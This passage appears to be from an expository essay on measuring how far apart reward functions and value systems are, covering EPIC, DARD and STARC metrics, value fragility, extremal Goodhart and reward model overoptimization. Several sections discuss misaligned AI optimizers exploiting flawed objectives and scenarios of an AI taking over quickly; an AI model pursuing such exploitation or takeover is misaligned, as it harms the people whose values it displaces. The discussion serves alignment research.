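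An agent moves between home and the beach, with *γ* = 0.5, so a reward one step later counts for half. One reward function gives it 2 for every step that ends at the beach. A second keeps that reward, but also adds 2 for every step that ends at the beach and subtracts 4 for every step that starts there. Each addition of 2 is followed one step later by a subtraction of 4, which is discounted to 2, so they cancel. An agent that starts at the beach also loses 4 on its first step, but this happens under every policy. Both reward functions therefore give the agent the same preferences.

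| Step | Simple reward | With bonus and charge | Either one after EPIC's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Home to beach | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Beach to home | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Beach to beach | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers call this kind of addition potential shaping. Its general form is *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*) for a step from state *s* to state *s*′. The function *Φ* gives each state a number, here 0 for home and 4 for the beach. Andrew Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best.

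Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, used this result to design a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by replacing the reward *R* for each step with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[*γR*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − *γR*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

The capital letters *S*, *A* and *S*′ stand for states and actions picked at random, and E means the average over those picks. The adjustment subtracts the average reward for leaving *s*, adds the discounted average reward for leaving *s*′, and subtracts a constant. For example, with the bonus and charge, the average reward is 2 for steps that start at home, −2 for steps that start at the beach and 0 overall. The reward for going from home to the beach becomes 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 1. The simple reward function also gives 1, because the adjustment removes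 all potential shaping.

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation *ρ* between the two adjusted functions, over a chosen sample of steps. The correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one is the other turned upside down. Adding a constant to either set, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes nothing. The Pearson distance is

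*D* = √((1 − *ρ*)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent goals, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

A distance between rewards can reveal disagreements that have not yet shown up in behaviour. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions for a small grid that have the same best route when the agent always moves where it intends. If the floor is slippery, one of them makes a detour away from a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, but anyone who only watched the agents on a dry floor might conclude that they had the same reward function.

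Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance between two agents' goals limits regret, the value an agent loses by its own standard when it follows the other agent's best policy instead of its own. They note that no distance could guarantee the converse, that low regret implies a small distance, in every environment. If the environment changes at random regardless of what anyone does, every policy is equally good and even opposite goals cause no regret.

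In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues criticised EPIC for using steps that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward function learned from real robots has arbitrary values for teleporting, and these distort the distance. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to pick steps that could at least roughly occur. But a DARD distance applies only to that environment, whereas EPIC allows for changes in how the environment works. Anyone comparing human values must also choose whether to count disagreements that have no consequences, such as a disagreement about how to treat ghosts if there are no ghosts.

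### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues generalised these ideas into a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics. To calculate one, we first remove from each reward function everything that can't affect the ranking of policies in the given environment. This includes potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that keeps the average the same. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails expects the same reward from tossing a fair coin as one that gets 5 either way. We then divide each function by a measure of its overall size and take the distance between the results. There are many acceptable ways to measure size and distance, so there are many STARC metrics. All of them give a distance of zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

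Two further properties connect these distances to regret. Write *J*₁(*π*) for the total that policy *π* can expect to earn under reward function *R*₁, and *range*₁ for the gap between the best and worst policies under *R*₁. A distance *d* is sound if there is a positive constant *U* such that, whenever the second agent likes *π*₂ at least as much as *π*₁,

*J*₁(*π*₁) − *J*₁(*π*₂) ≤ *U* × *range*₁ × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

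It is complete if there is a positive constant *L* such that, for any two reward functions, we can find policies *π*₁ and *π*₂ for which the second agent likes *π*₂ at least as much and

*J*₁(*π*₁) − *J*₁(*π*₂) ≥ *L* × *range*₁ × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

If a sound distance between two agents is small, no change of policy that the second agent would accept can make the first agent lose more than a small share of what is at stake. If a complete distance is large, the second agent would accept some change that makes the first agent lose a lot. Completeness also requires the distance to be zero when both agents are indifferent between all policies.

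EPIC has neither property. Its guarantee measures regret relative to the size of the numbers in the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good. EPIC can also give a positive distance between reward functions that rank policies in the same order. DARD isn't complete either. Skalse and colleagues describe a world in which three states follow one another in a loop whatever the agent does. All policies do equally well there, but DARD can still give a positive distance between two reward functions because they score impossible steps differently.

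Every STARC metric is both sound and complete. Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two distances *d* and *d*′ with both properties are bilipschitz equivalent, which means that there are positive constants *ℓ* and *u* such that, for every pair of reward functions,

*ℓ* × *d* ≤ *d*′ ≤ *u* × *d*

To see why, consider the largest regret that a switch acceptable to the second agent could cause the first, as a share of the first agent's range. Because both distances are sound and complete, each lies between two multiples of this quantity, and therefore between two multiples of the other distance.

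Skalse and colleagues describe their result as "essentially a complete answer" to how we should measure the distance between reward functions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) adopt one STARC metric as their standard and remark that the choice is not very consequential. That is reasonable for their purpose of proving when a method that infers goals from behaviour will get close to the truth, because if the error shrinks to zero under one sound and complete distance, it shrinks to zero under all of them. The choice matters more for judging which of two value systems is nearer to a third.

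### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 pseudometrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pseudometric, they calculated the correlation between its distances and the regret from following the policy that is best for the other reward function in the pair. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. It was 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same formulas for size and distance but subtracted the reward an agent acting at random could expect, an adjustment they call VAL.

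The choice of those formulas also affected the scores. When the researchers added up absolute differences instead of squared ones, the score for VAL rose to 0.873. With one pair of formulas based on the largest single value, the score for EPIC's adjustment fell to 0.052. So of two distances designed to ignore the same differences, one may predict regret well and the other hardly at all.

A second experiment used a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The researchers estimated distances from the true reward function to four others:

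| Reward function compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same, with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A second, less important target added | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| The exact opposite | 1.71 |

The order is what Skalse and colleagues expected. But the shaped version is equivalent to the original, so the true distance is 0 rather than 0.90. They think the estimate is too high because it adds up absolute values, so random errors can't cancel. Exact opposites should be at distance 2 on this scale, so the noise squeezed a true range of 0 to 2 into 0.90 to 1.71. The estimates are good enough to rank these goals but not to say one is twice as far away as another. They are also the best case, because the researchers wrote all the reward functions themselves.

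Later work has mostly dealt with practical problems. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider cases where we observe only a few of the possible steps. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares will take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC becomes unreliable when so many steps are missing. STARC metrics based on VAL need an estimate of how well a policy would do from each state, which can take nearly as much computation as training the agent. The paper's own distance, SRRD, averages over the steps that appear in the data.

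They tested it by guessing which agent a reward function came from, based on the most similar reward functions whose sources they knew. When the reward functions were based on the score in the video game StarCraft II, the guesses were right 76.5% of the time with SRRD, 67.4% with EPIC and 65.5% with no adjustment. When they wrote the reward functions for hospital records, the guesses were right 59.2%, 56.5% and 53.5% of the time. As with the diplomat's quarrels, we can use data to settle which distance is best for this purpose.

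Researchers still use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether models that assign rewards based on images and text are closer to the true reward after extra training. Researchers also choose distances that require more or less agreement. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several, from weak ones that require only that two goals have the same best action to strong ones that require the whole pattern of rewards to match. The pseudometric in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) ignores any bonus that depends on the situation but not on the action, since such a bonus can't change a decision.

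### Four agents and four futures

We can try out these distances on the debate about the future by imagining four possible outcomes:

- (a) rich conscious lives
- (b) a single blissful experience, repeated endlessly
- (c) art, science and conversation with nobody conscious
- (d) paperclips

We also need four agents. The near miss rates most things roughly as humans do, but doesn't care whether anyone is conscious to enjoy the culture. The strange posthuman reverses the human ratings of rich lives and bliss. The paperclip maximizer cares only about (d).

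| | (a) Rich lives | (b) Bliss | (c) Unconscious culture | (d) Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 9 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Posthuman | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclip maximizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each agent makes a single choice, so we only need to subtract its average and adjust for size, and the Pearson correlation does both. The human and the posthuman both have an average of 3.25. The human's deviations from it are 6.75, −0.25, −3.25 and −3.25, and the posthuman's are −0.25, 6.75, −3.25 and −3.25. Multiplying the two agents' deviations for each outcome and adding the products gives 17.75. Each agent's squared deviations add up to 66.75, so *ρ* = 17.75/66.75 ≈ 0.27 and the distance is √(0.73/2) ≈ 0.61. The same calculation gives a distance from the human of 0.55 for the near miss and 0.85 for the maximizer.

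The near miss comes out slightly closer to the human than the posthuman does, but other respectable measures put the posthuman closer. The Kemeny distance from the human is 1 for the posthuman and 2.5 for the near miss, which moves (c) from the bottom to the top. On Nishimura and Ok's measure, the posthuman is at 8 and the near miss at 13.

Switching to another distance from the STARC family can also reverse the order. One such distance subtracts each agent's average utility, divides by the gap between its highest and lowest utility, and takes the largest difference on any one outcome. Under this distance, the near miss is at about 0.78 and the posthuman at 0.70. This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which allows *d*′ to be anywhere from *ℓ* to *u* times *d*. If the constants were one half and two, two goals at distances 0.55 and 0.61 under one measure could be at 1.0 and 0.4 under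 the other. The theorem guarantees that the order stays the same only when one distance is more than *u*/*ℓ* times the other.

Worst-case regret, which the theorem ties to all these distances, doesn't separate the agents much either. The posthuman is indifferent between rich lives for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of bliss and a 70% chance of unconscious culture, since both are worth 3 to it. To humans, the rich lives are worth 10 and the gamble is worth 0.9 on average. The near miss would gladly exchange (a) for (c), and the maximizer would gladly exchange (a) for (d). Humans would lose all 10 points in either exchange. As a share of the 10 points at stake, worst-case regret is 0.91 for the posthuman and 1 for the other two.

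### Changing the list of outcomes

The distances also depend on which outcomes we include, even when nobody's values change. Suppose we add 96 outcomes that all four agents rate 0, such as different arrangements of gravel. The maximizer's distance falls from 0.85 to 0.71. It rates rich lives 0, which was well below its average over the original four outcomes, so the rating looked like opposition to what humans want most. The added outcomes bring its average close to 0, so the same rating now looks like indifference.

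We can also split an outcome, as we split art on Hanson's list. Suppose we split (c) into two outcomes, one with robots and one with simulated people, and the agents rate both as they rated (c). The posthuman is then closer to us than the near miss. If we split (c) into twenty outcomes, all rated the same way, the near miss becomes the farthest of the three from us.

| Pearson distance from the human | Near miss | Posthuman | Paperclip maximizer |
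|---|---|---|---|
| Original four outcomes | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 96 outcomes added that all rate 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| (c) split into two | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| (c) split into twenty | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Counting each of the twenty versions of (c) only a twentieth as much would restore the original figures, but somebody then has to decide how much each outcome should count. Giving the original four equal weight was already such a decision. Weighting outcomes by how likely they are would work for some purposes, but the distance between two value systems would then change whenever the forecast did.

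In EPIC, the sample of steps plays the role of these weights. To show what can go wrong, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage. It matches the true one except near one spot in a maze, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. When an agent moving at random supplied the steps, the distance between Mirage and the true reward function was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 for a learned reward function on which agents later trained successfully. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30 on average, compared with −5 for those trained on the true reward. When the researchers mixed random steps with an expert's, the sample included the spot and the distance rose to 0.397. Comparing the values of humans and AIs only in situations that both have already faced could similarly miss important differences.

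### Opposites and indifference

With the Pearson distance, the agent farthest from the human in the table rates the four outcomes 0, 7, 10 and 10. It likes what we dislike and rates rich conscious lives lowest. An agent whose ratings are uncorrelated with ours is at a distance of 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees when opposites are 180 degrees apart. The maximizer's distance from us moves toward 0.71 as we add irrelevant outcomes.

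Pearson distance is undefined for an agent that cares about nothing, because the formula would divide by zero, but STARC metrics can include such an agent. Skalse and colleagues mention a version based on angles that places it at 90 degrees. Skalse and Abate's standard version runs from 0 to 1 and places it at 0.5 from every agent that cares about something.

This arrangement makes sense if we compare preferences, since someone who wants you to suffer disagrees with you more than someone who doesn't care. But people usually treat the paperclip maximizer as the extreme case of alien values, even though it is indifferent to us. It is frightening because its favourite future would contain so little of value. By that test, it is equal to our exact opposite in this table, since the favourite outcomes of both are worth 0 to us.

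### Having the same things to compare

All these distances require both agents to have preferences about the same outcomes. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) have a similar requirement in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they infer what people care about from their behaviour. They start with a list of the values that matter in a given setting, such as choosing a route through a city, and represent each agent's value system by the weights the agent gives to those values. This makes it easy to compare two travellers with different weights, but the model cannot represent a traveller's concern for something that isn't on the list.

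Strange posthumans may care about many such things. Suppose they most want a kind of experience that nobody today could have or imagine. We could put 0 in the human row for that outcome, but this would treat ignorance as indifference. We could leave the outcome out, but then the comparison would omit the strangest part of their values. Or we could estimate how a human would rate the experience after learning what it was like, but then we would be measuring the distance to someone whose values might have changed through learning about it.

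Even familiar outcomes can be hard to match between agents. Two sisters who each want to inherit the family house have the same preferences if we describe the outcome as "I get the house" and opposite ones if we describe it as "Ana gets the house". *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) avoids this problem by defining misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have goals that conflict. The sisters are badly misaligned under this definition, however similar their characters. That seems right if we want to know whether two agents can live together. But Hanson's question about whether our descendants will resemble us has more to do with the first description, under which the sisters agree.

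## What optimized values would produce: small differences and large losses

People who fear a future run by other minds worry less about how those minds would rank every possible outcome than about which outcome they would bring about. This suggests a second way to compare value systems. We can ask what share of the best attainable value, by our standard, a future would contain if another agent got exactly what it wanted. Call this share the value retained. Let *u* be our utility function, with 0 for a worthless future. If *x* is the attainable future that we would like most and *y* is the one that the other agent would like most, then

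value retained = *u*(*y*) / *u*(*x*)

In the table of four agents and four futures, humans rate rich conscious lives highest, at 10. The posthuman would create endless bliss, which humans rate 3, so it would retain 30% of that value. The near miss would create unconscious culture, which humans rate 0, so it would retain none of it, the same as the paperclip maximizer. By Pearson distance, however, the near miss was closest to humans, with the posthuman slightly farther away and the maximizer much farther.

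Value retained also stays the same under the changes to the list of outcomes that alter the Pearson distance. Adding 96 arrangements of gravel, or splitting unconscious culture into twenty varieties, makes no difference because it doesn't affect what each agent's favourite future is worth to us.

But unlike the distances between goals, this measure needs a meaningful zero. If we add universal torture to the list, rate it −90 and measure value from there, paperclips retain 90 of the possible 100 points and endless bliss retains 93. The order is the same, but "90% retained" doesn't sound like a catastrophe. Anyone who says a future would lose all value has chosen something like an empty universe as the zero.

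The measure also depends on which outcomes are possible. If nobody could make art or do science without being conscious, optimizing the near miss would produce its second-ranked outcome, rich lives. The value retained would rise from 0 to 100%, although nobody's values had changed.

The loss also depends on whose values win. Our favourite future scores 9 out of 10 by the near miss's values, so someone who held those values would lose only a tenth if we got our way, whereas we would lose everything if they got theirs. The share lost is therefore not symmetric, as a distance should be, and it also violates the triangle inequality. Suppose a grandmother cares only about unconscious culture, a mother has the near miss's values and a daughter has ours. The grandmother loses nothing if the mother gets her way, and the mother loses 10% if the daughter gets hers, yet the grandmother loses everything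 if the daughter gets her way. Values can therefore change over generations so that each generation loses little if its children get their way, but the first loses everything if the last does.

### Yudkowsky's examples

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He thinks the strange minds he would welcome will come about only if their values descend from ours, and he expects something dull otherwise.

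Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out one value. A mind with almost every human value but no dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted to feel that it had made a discovery or found love, but didn't care whether it really had, would live in a permanent illusion. A mind that valued everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he admits that he doesn't quite know whether this is possible. The first and last examples correspond to endless bliss and unconscious culture in our table.

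Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this damaging, but not that every omission would. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities for which losing even one would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved just those few. He doesn't expect other minds to acquire our kind of boredom by themselves, because an efficient optimizer would explore for a while and then repeat the best option it had found.

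He has also claimed more generally, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness would rapidly reduce the value created by an AI that followed it. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the extreme case of putting a minus sign in front of a specification, which changes roughly one bit but leads an optimizer to produce the worst possible outcome. The note also says that small changes usually have small effects, so we need an argument for thinking that values are an exception.

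### Extremal Goodhart

The usual argument starts from Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of several versions of the law, illustrates the mildest one with basketball. Height helps, but the best player may be 6 foot 3, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. Choosing players by height is disappointing but still better than choosing at random. In the extremal version, the highest scores occur only in circumstances so unusual that the score may no longer be related to the goal.

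Carlsmith sets out how this could apply to values:

1. A slightly wrong utility function agrees fairly well with the true one over a limited range of possibilities.
2. An extreme optimizer searches a much larger range.
3. Over that larger range, the correlation between the two functions breaks down.
4. Learning that a future has the highest possible score on the wrong function therefore tells us nothing about its true value, so we should expect it to be about as good as a future picked at random.
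5. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing to us.

He doesn't think the argument is airtight, and says someone would need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) begins to explain this by treating a measure as the true goal plus an error. It proves that the effect of optimizing the measure depends on how common extreme errors are.

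Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting for ever higher scores raises the goal without limit. For example, if the variance of the goal is four times that of an unrelated error, about 80% of a very high score is real value. Yet the correlation between score and goal among the selected options falls towards zero, even though those options are far better than average. A defender of step 4 therefore needs to show more than a vanishing correlation.

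The results are worse when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. (Wealth has a heavy tail, while height has a light one.) If the goal has a light tail and the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of it, the highest scores mostly reflect huge errors, and further optimization stops helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which further optimization does harm, because large errors tend to accompany small amounts of the goal. In one version, doubling the score that an option must reach cuts the expected amount of the goal to about a quarter of what it was. Nobody knows which of these cases best describes the errors that a successor would make about our values.

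Competition for resources can also cause large losses. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider an agent with limited resources whose objective covers only some of the things that its principal, the person it works for, cares about. They identify the exact conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective indefinitely drives the principal's utility arbitrarily low. The omissions Yudkowsky describes make an objective incomplete in this way. In the model, the principal can do better by updating the objective over time.

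### Omissions and learned errors

Katja Grace doubts that omissions are typical errors. A person who tries to define a good future in words may well forget consciousness, just as someone describing a face may forget nostrils. But modern AI systems learn from examples, and those that have learned to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She expects a system that learned about human flourishing this way to have an imperfect idea of it, but one much closer to ours. The future it created might look to us like a wondrous utopia, though not the best one we could have designed.

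Grace also questions whether an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct its values faster than its influence grows. People already live with corporations and political processes whose aims don't quite match their own, and use laws and social pressure to restrain them.

Her comparison with faces has a weakness, because a face generator is built to produce typical faces, while an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, draws this distinction. Typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, but optimizing too hard takes the agent outside the typical range.

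Learned errors can cause harm under optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) optimized answers against a learned model that scored their quality, then graded them with a separate "gold" model that stood in for the truth. With more optimization, the gold scores rose and then fell. A scoring model might, for instance, learn from its examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers. Nobody had removed a whole component of quality from the scoring model, but optimization still exploited its errors. The harm shrank smoothly as the scoring models got larger, however, which gives Grace some support.

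### Turner and Wentworth on what fragility means

The AI researcher Alex Turner, reviewing Grace's post and the comments under it, concluded that people were debating an incomplete question. He says fragility is a kind of sensitivity: how much worse the future becomes, by human standards, when we change the motives of those who shape it. We therefore have to specify which changes we mean and how motives lead to outcomes. Changing the training of an AI that learns human values is different from changing the utility function of an AI that maximizes it. Two AIs with the same flawed values can also produce very different futures if only one of them optimizes to the limit.

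Turner thinks this explains why people talk past each other. Two people may agree completely about how far the AIs' values are from ours, but the one who expects a powerful maximizer to take over quickly will call value fragile, while the one who expects gradual change, with people correcting AIs as they go, will say it isn't. Turner does not dismiss Yudkowsky's original claim, though. A decent world uses resources that would serve most other purposes better elsewhere, so something has to steer the future towards what people care about.

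Another AI researcher, John Wentworth, had commented under Grace's post that "distance" has no fixed meaning here. Two possibilities that are close in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world. Value might be robust to changes that are small in human concepts but fragile to changes that are small in some other space. Turner quoted this comment in his review and called it a good point, but complained that it did not show the dynamics.

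Wentworth replied that leaving them out was an advantage. He wanted to study fragility once and reuse the answer in many scenarios, so he proposed asking "under what distance metric(s) are human values fragile?" and then working out which metric suits each scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant metric probably depends on what that AI treats as similar. If AI-run companies compete for control, outcomes may count as similar when they are equally profitable.

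Turner asked whether the question still needed some dynamics to be well defined. Wentworth said that once we know which altered values to consider, we can test them without asking where they came from. They then found that they had been dividing the problem differently. Turner imagined changing one thing, such as the agent's utility function, and counting everything else as dynamics. In Wentworth's restatement, an agent takes the action that is best by an altered utility function *u*′, and we check whether that action scores nearly as high under the original function *u* as the best action by *u*. This is almost the same as asking how much value is retained.

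Wentworth then suggested comparing states of the world instead of actions, with constraints to specify which states the dynamics could reach. Turner agreed that the comparison was basically what he had in mind, but was unsure whether there were good theorems to find. By this point they disagreed about little except where to include the dynamics, which Wentworth's proposal had reintroduced as constraints.

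To illustrate the role of constraints, Wentworth offered a toy model. Around the best possible state, utility is like the top of a hill that may be steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Suppose that

*u* = 100 − 0.1*x*² − 10*y*²

where *x* is how far the future's music is from our ideal, and *y* is how far the amount of freedom is from our ideal. Moving 3 units along *x* costs 0.9 points, but moving 3 units along *y* costs 90. If the constraints allow only *x* to vary, any reachable state near the top is almost as good as the best one. If they allow *y* to vary, an altered utility function that shifts the optimum in that direction does great damage. (Mathematicians measure the steepness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, a matrix that records how utility curves.)

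The same hill supports Turner's point that we need to say what we are changing. Suppose we change the utility function by a fixed amount, instead of the optimum. Adding 2*x* shifts the optimum to *x* = 10, which loses 10 points under the original function. Adding 2*y* shifts it only to *y* = 0.1, which loses 0.1 points. The flat direction is now the dangerous one, because the optimum moves much farther where the slope is gentle.

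Wentworth admitted that his model has many problems. One is that it covers only the area around the best state, whereas in extremal Goodhart the optimizer finds a completely different peak far away.

### When a small difference guarantees a small loss

Mathematicians have answered Wentworth's question for sound distances, which cap relative regret at a constant *U* times the distance. If *U* is 50 and the distance is 0.0002, we lose at most 1% of what is at stake, however hard the other agent optimizes.

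The simplest case shows why the intensity of optimization doesn't matter. Suppose our utility function and another agent's differ by at most *ε* on every outcome. We would choose outcome *x*, and the other agent would choose *y*. The other agent rates *x* at most *ε* lower than we do, rates *y* at least as high as *x*, and rates *y* at most *ε* higher than we do. So by our standard *y* is at most 2*ε* worse than *x*. Turner mentions a similar bound of 2*ε* on the regret at each step.

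So value can't be fragile under a sound distance, in the sense that arbitrarily small differences can cause large losses. Claims of fragility must be about other kinds of closeness, such as the length of a description. The minus sign changes one bit of a specification but moves the goal as far as the Pearson distance allows. Leaving consciousness out of a definition of a good future may save only a few words, but the near miss, which places no value on it, was at a distance of 0.55 from us, which is not small.

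Psychological similarity isn't a sound measure either. Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want happiness to outweigh suffering by as much as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it.

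*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about another small-looking change. An agent can earn a large reward *M* at its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose its reward function also gives *M*/20 for being at an intermediate goal meant only as a means to the final one. The agent can now earn more on average by staying at the intermediate goal forever. Similarly, someone who saves for retirement may come to like money slightly for its own sake and never retire. Only one number in the reward function changed, but a sound distance between the old and new functions can't be negligible, because the agent no longer pursues its original goal.

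Even a sound metric may guarantee little, because *U* can be very large. The proof by Skalse and colleagues uses a constant that contains the factor 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount for each step of delay. This factor is 100 when *γ* is 0.99 and a million when *γ* is 0.999999, as it might be for an agent that cares almost as much about the distant future as about today. Skalse and colleagues note that tighter constants may exist for particular metrics.

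Some of the looseness is unavoidable. Suppose there are 10,000 possible futures, and we rate half of them 1 and the other half 0. Another agent gives every future the same rating we do, except for one that we rate 0 and it rates 2. If the agent gets to choose, it will pick that future and we will lose everything, yet the Pearson distance between us is only about 0.02, so *U* must be at least 50. With a trillion futures, the distance would be 0.000002 and *U* at least 500,000, so even a tiny distance may not guarantee any limit on our loss.

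So the practical question is whether the processes that give our successors their values, such as training for AIs and upbringing for children, get close enough for the guarantee to apply. *Formalizing the fragility of values* addresses this question for AIs with a guess that, of the approximations to human values they might really acquire, a non-trivial fraction would lead to catastrophe and a non-trivial fraction to a good outcome.

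### Extreme and mild optimization

Carlsmith later defined value fragility for agents in general, not just humans. The definition compares agents' values on reflection, meaning the values an agent would hold after learning more and resolving its inner conflicts in ways it accepts. Value is fragile if, when two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, we should expect a future optimized very intensely for one agent to be worth little to the other. The definition doesn't address whether people who start out slightly different would end up with different values on reflection.

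He doesn't think this always holds. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be happy with a paperclip maximizer's ideal future, although the maximizer might be very disappointed with the other agent's. An agent that cares somewhat about what others want may leave them with much of what they want. And people who mainly want to prevent suffering have little to fear from a universe of paperclips or rocks. Step 5 of the Goodhart argument fails for them because they don't mind a random arrangement of matter, as long as it doesn't suffer.

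The intensity of optimization matters most when values are similar. Carlsmith worries that the paperclip example makes value seem more fragile than it is, because human values and paperclips are so different that even a moderate effort to promote one produces little of the other. He asks us to imagine AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly odd concepts of all three. In ordinary situations they may behave much as we would like, and their goals may lead to different results from ours only under extreme optimization.

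We can see the effect in the table by replacing each agent with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-rated fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one. If the fraction is a half, the near miss picks either unconscious culture or rich lives, so humans can expect 5 points out of 10 instead of none. They can expect 6.5 from the posthuman. From the maximizer, which had tied with the near miss at zero, they can now expect about 2.2, because it picks either paperclips or one of the other three futures, which it rates equally.

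Powerful agents might not optimize to the extreme, and Carlsmith treats extreme optimization as a further assumption. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%. Carlsmith is less sure that dividing power among many agents would help, though many people have that intuition. If one agent fills its share of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, the result is no better for us than paperclips alone.

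The Goodhart argument applies to differences in values however small, so it also covers differences between people. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with endless repetition or perfect illusions. If they would keep these views on reflection, they seem to count as paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips, but he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do with total control of it. People get along partly because nobody has that much power, so they never have to find out what others would do with it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that if every powerful being with different values made our situation worse, population growth would be bad for each of us. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

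## Distances measured so far between people, cultures and language models

We could write down the utilities of the agents in the last two sections. We don't have a list of utilities for real people or AI systems, so to measure how far apart their values are, we must first find out what they value. Most researchers do this with questionnaires.

### Ten values and a world survey

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that ten basic values guide people's lives: power, achievement, hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to us), tradition, conformity and security. People give these values different weights. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones such as tradition and conformity close together and conflicting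 ones such as power and universalism on opposite sides.

Researchers identify a respondent's priorities by describing imaginary people and asking how similar the respondent is to each one. A typical description is "It is important to him/her to have a good time." It comes from a revised questionnaire with 57 descriptions, which *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) uses to compare 19 narrower values instead of ten. Splitting a value this way can change the distances, as with "art" on Hanson's list.

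The World Values Survey asks people about religion, politics, work, family and other topics. Its seventh wave had 260 questions about values and covered 57 countries, according to *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Distances between countries

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues used this survey in *Beyond WEIRD Psychology* (2020) to measure how far countries are culturally from the United States and from China. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.) They borrowed a statistic from genetics, the fixation index or *F*<sub>ST</sub>, which measures how much of the variation in two populations lies between them rather than within them. The cultural version, the Association for Psychological Science explains, replaces gene variants with survey answers.

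For a single question, let *H*<sub>S</sub> be the chance that two people picked at random from the same country give different answers, averaged over the two countries. Let *H*<sub>T</sub> be the same chance when we pick both people from the combined population. Then

*F*<sub>ST</sub> = (*H*<sub>T</sub> − *H*<sub>S</sub>) / *H*<sub>T</sub>

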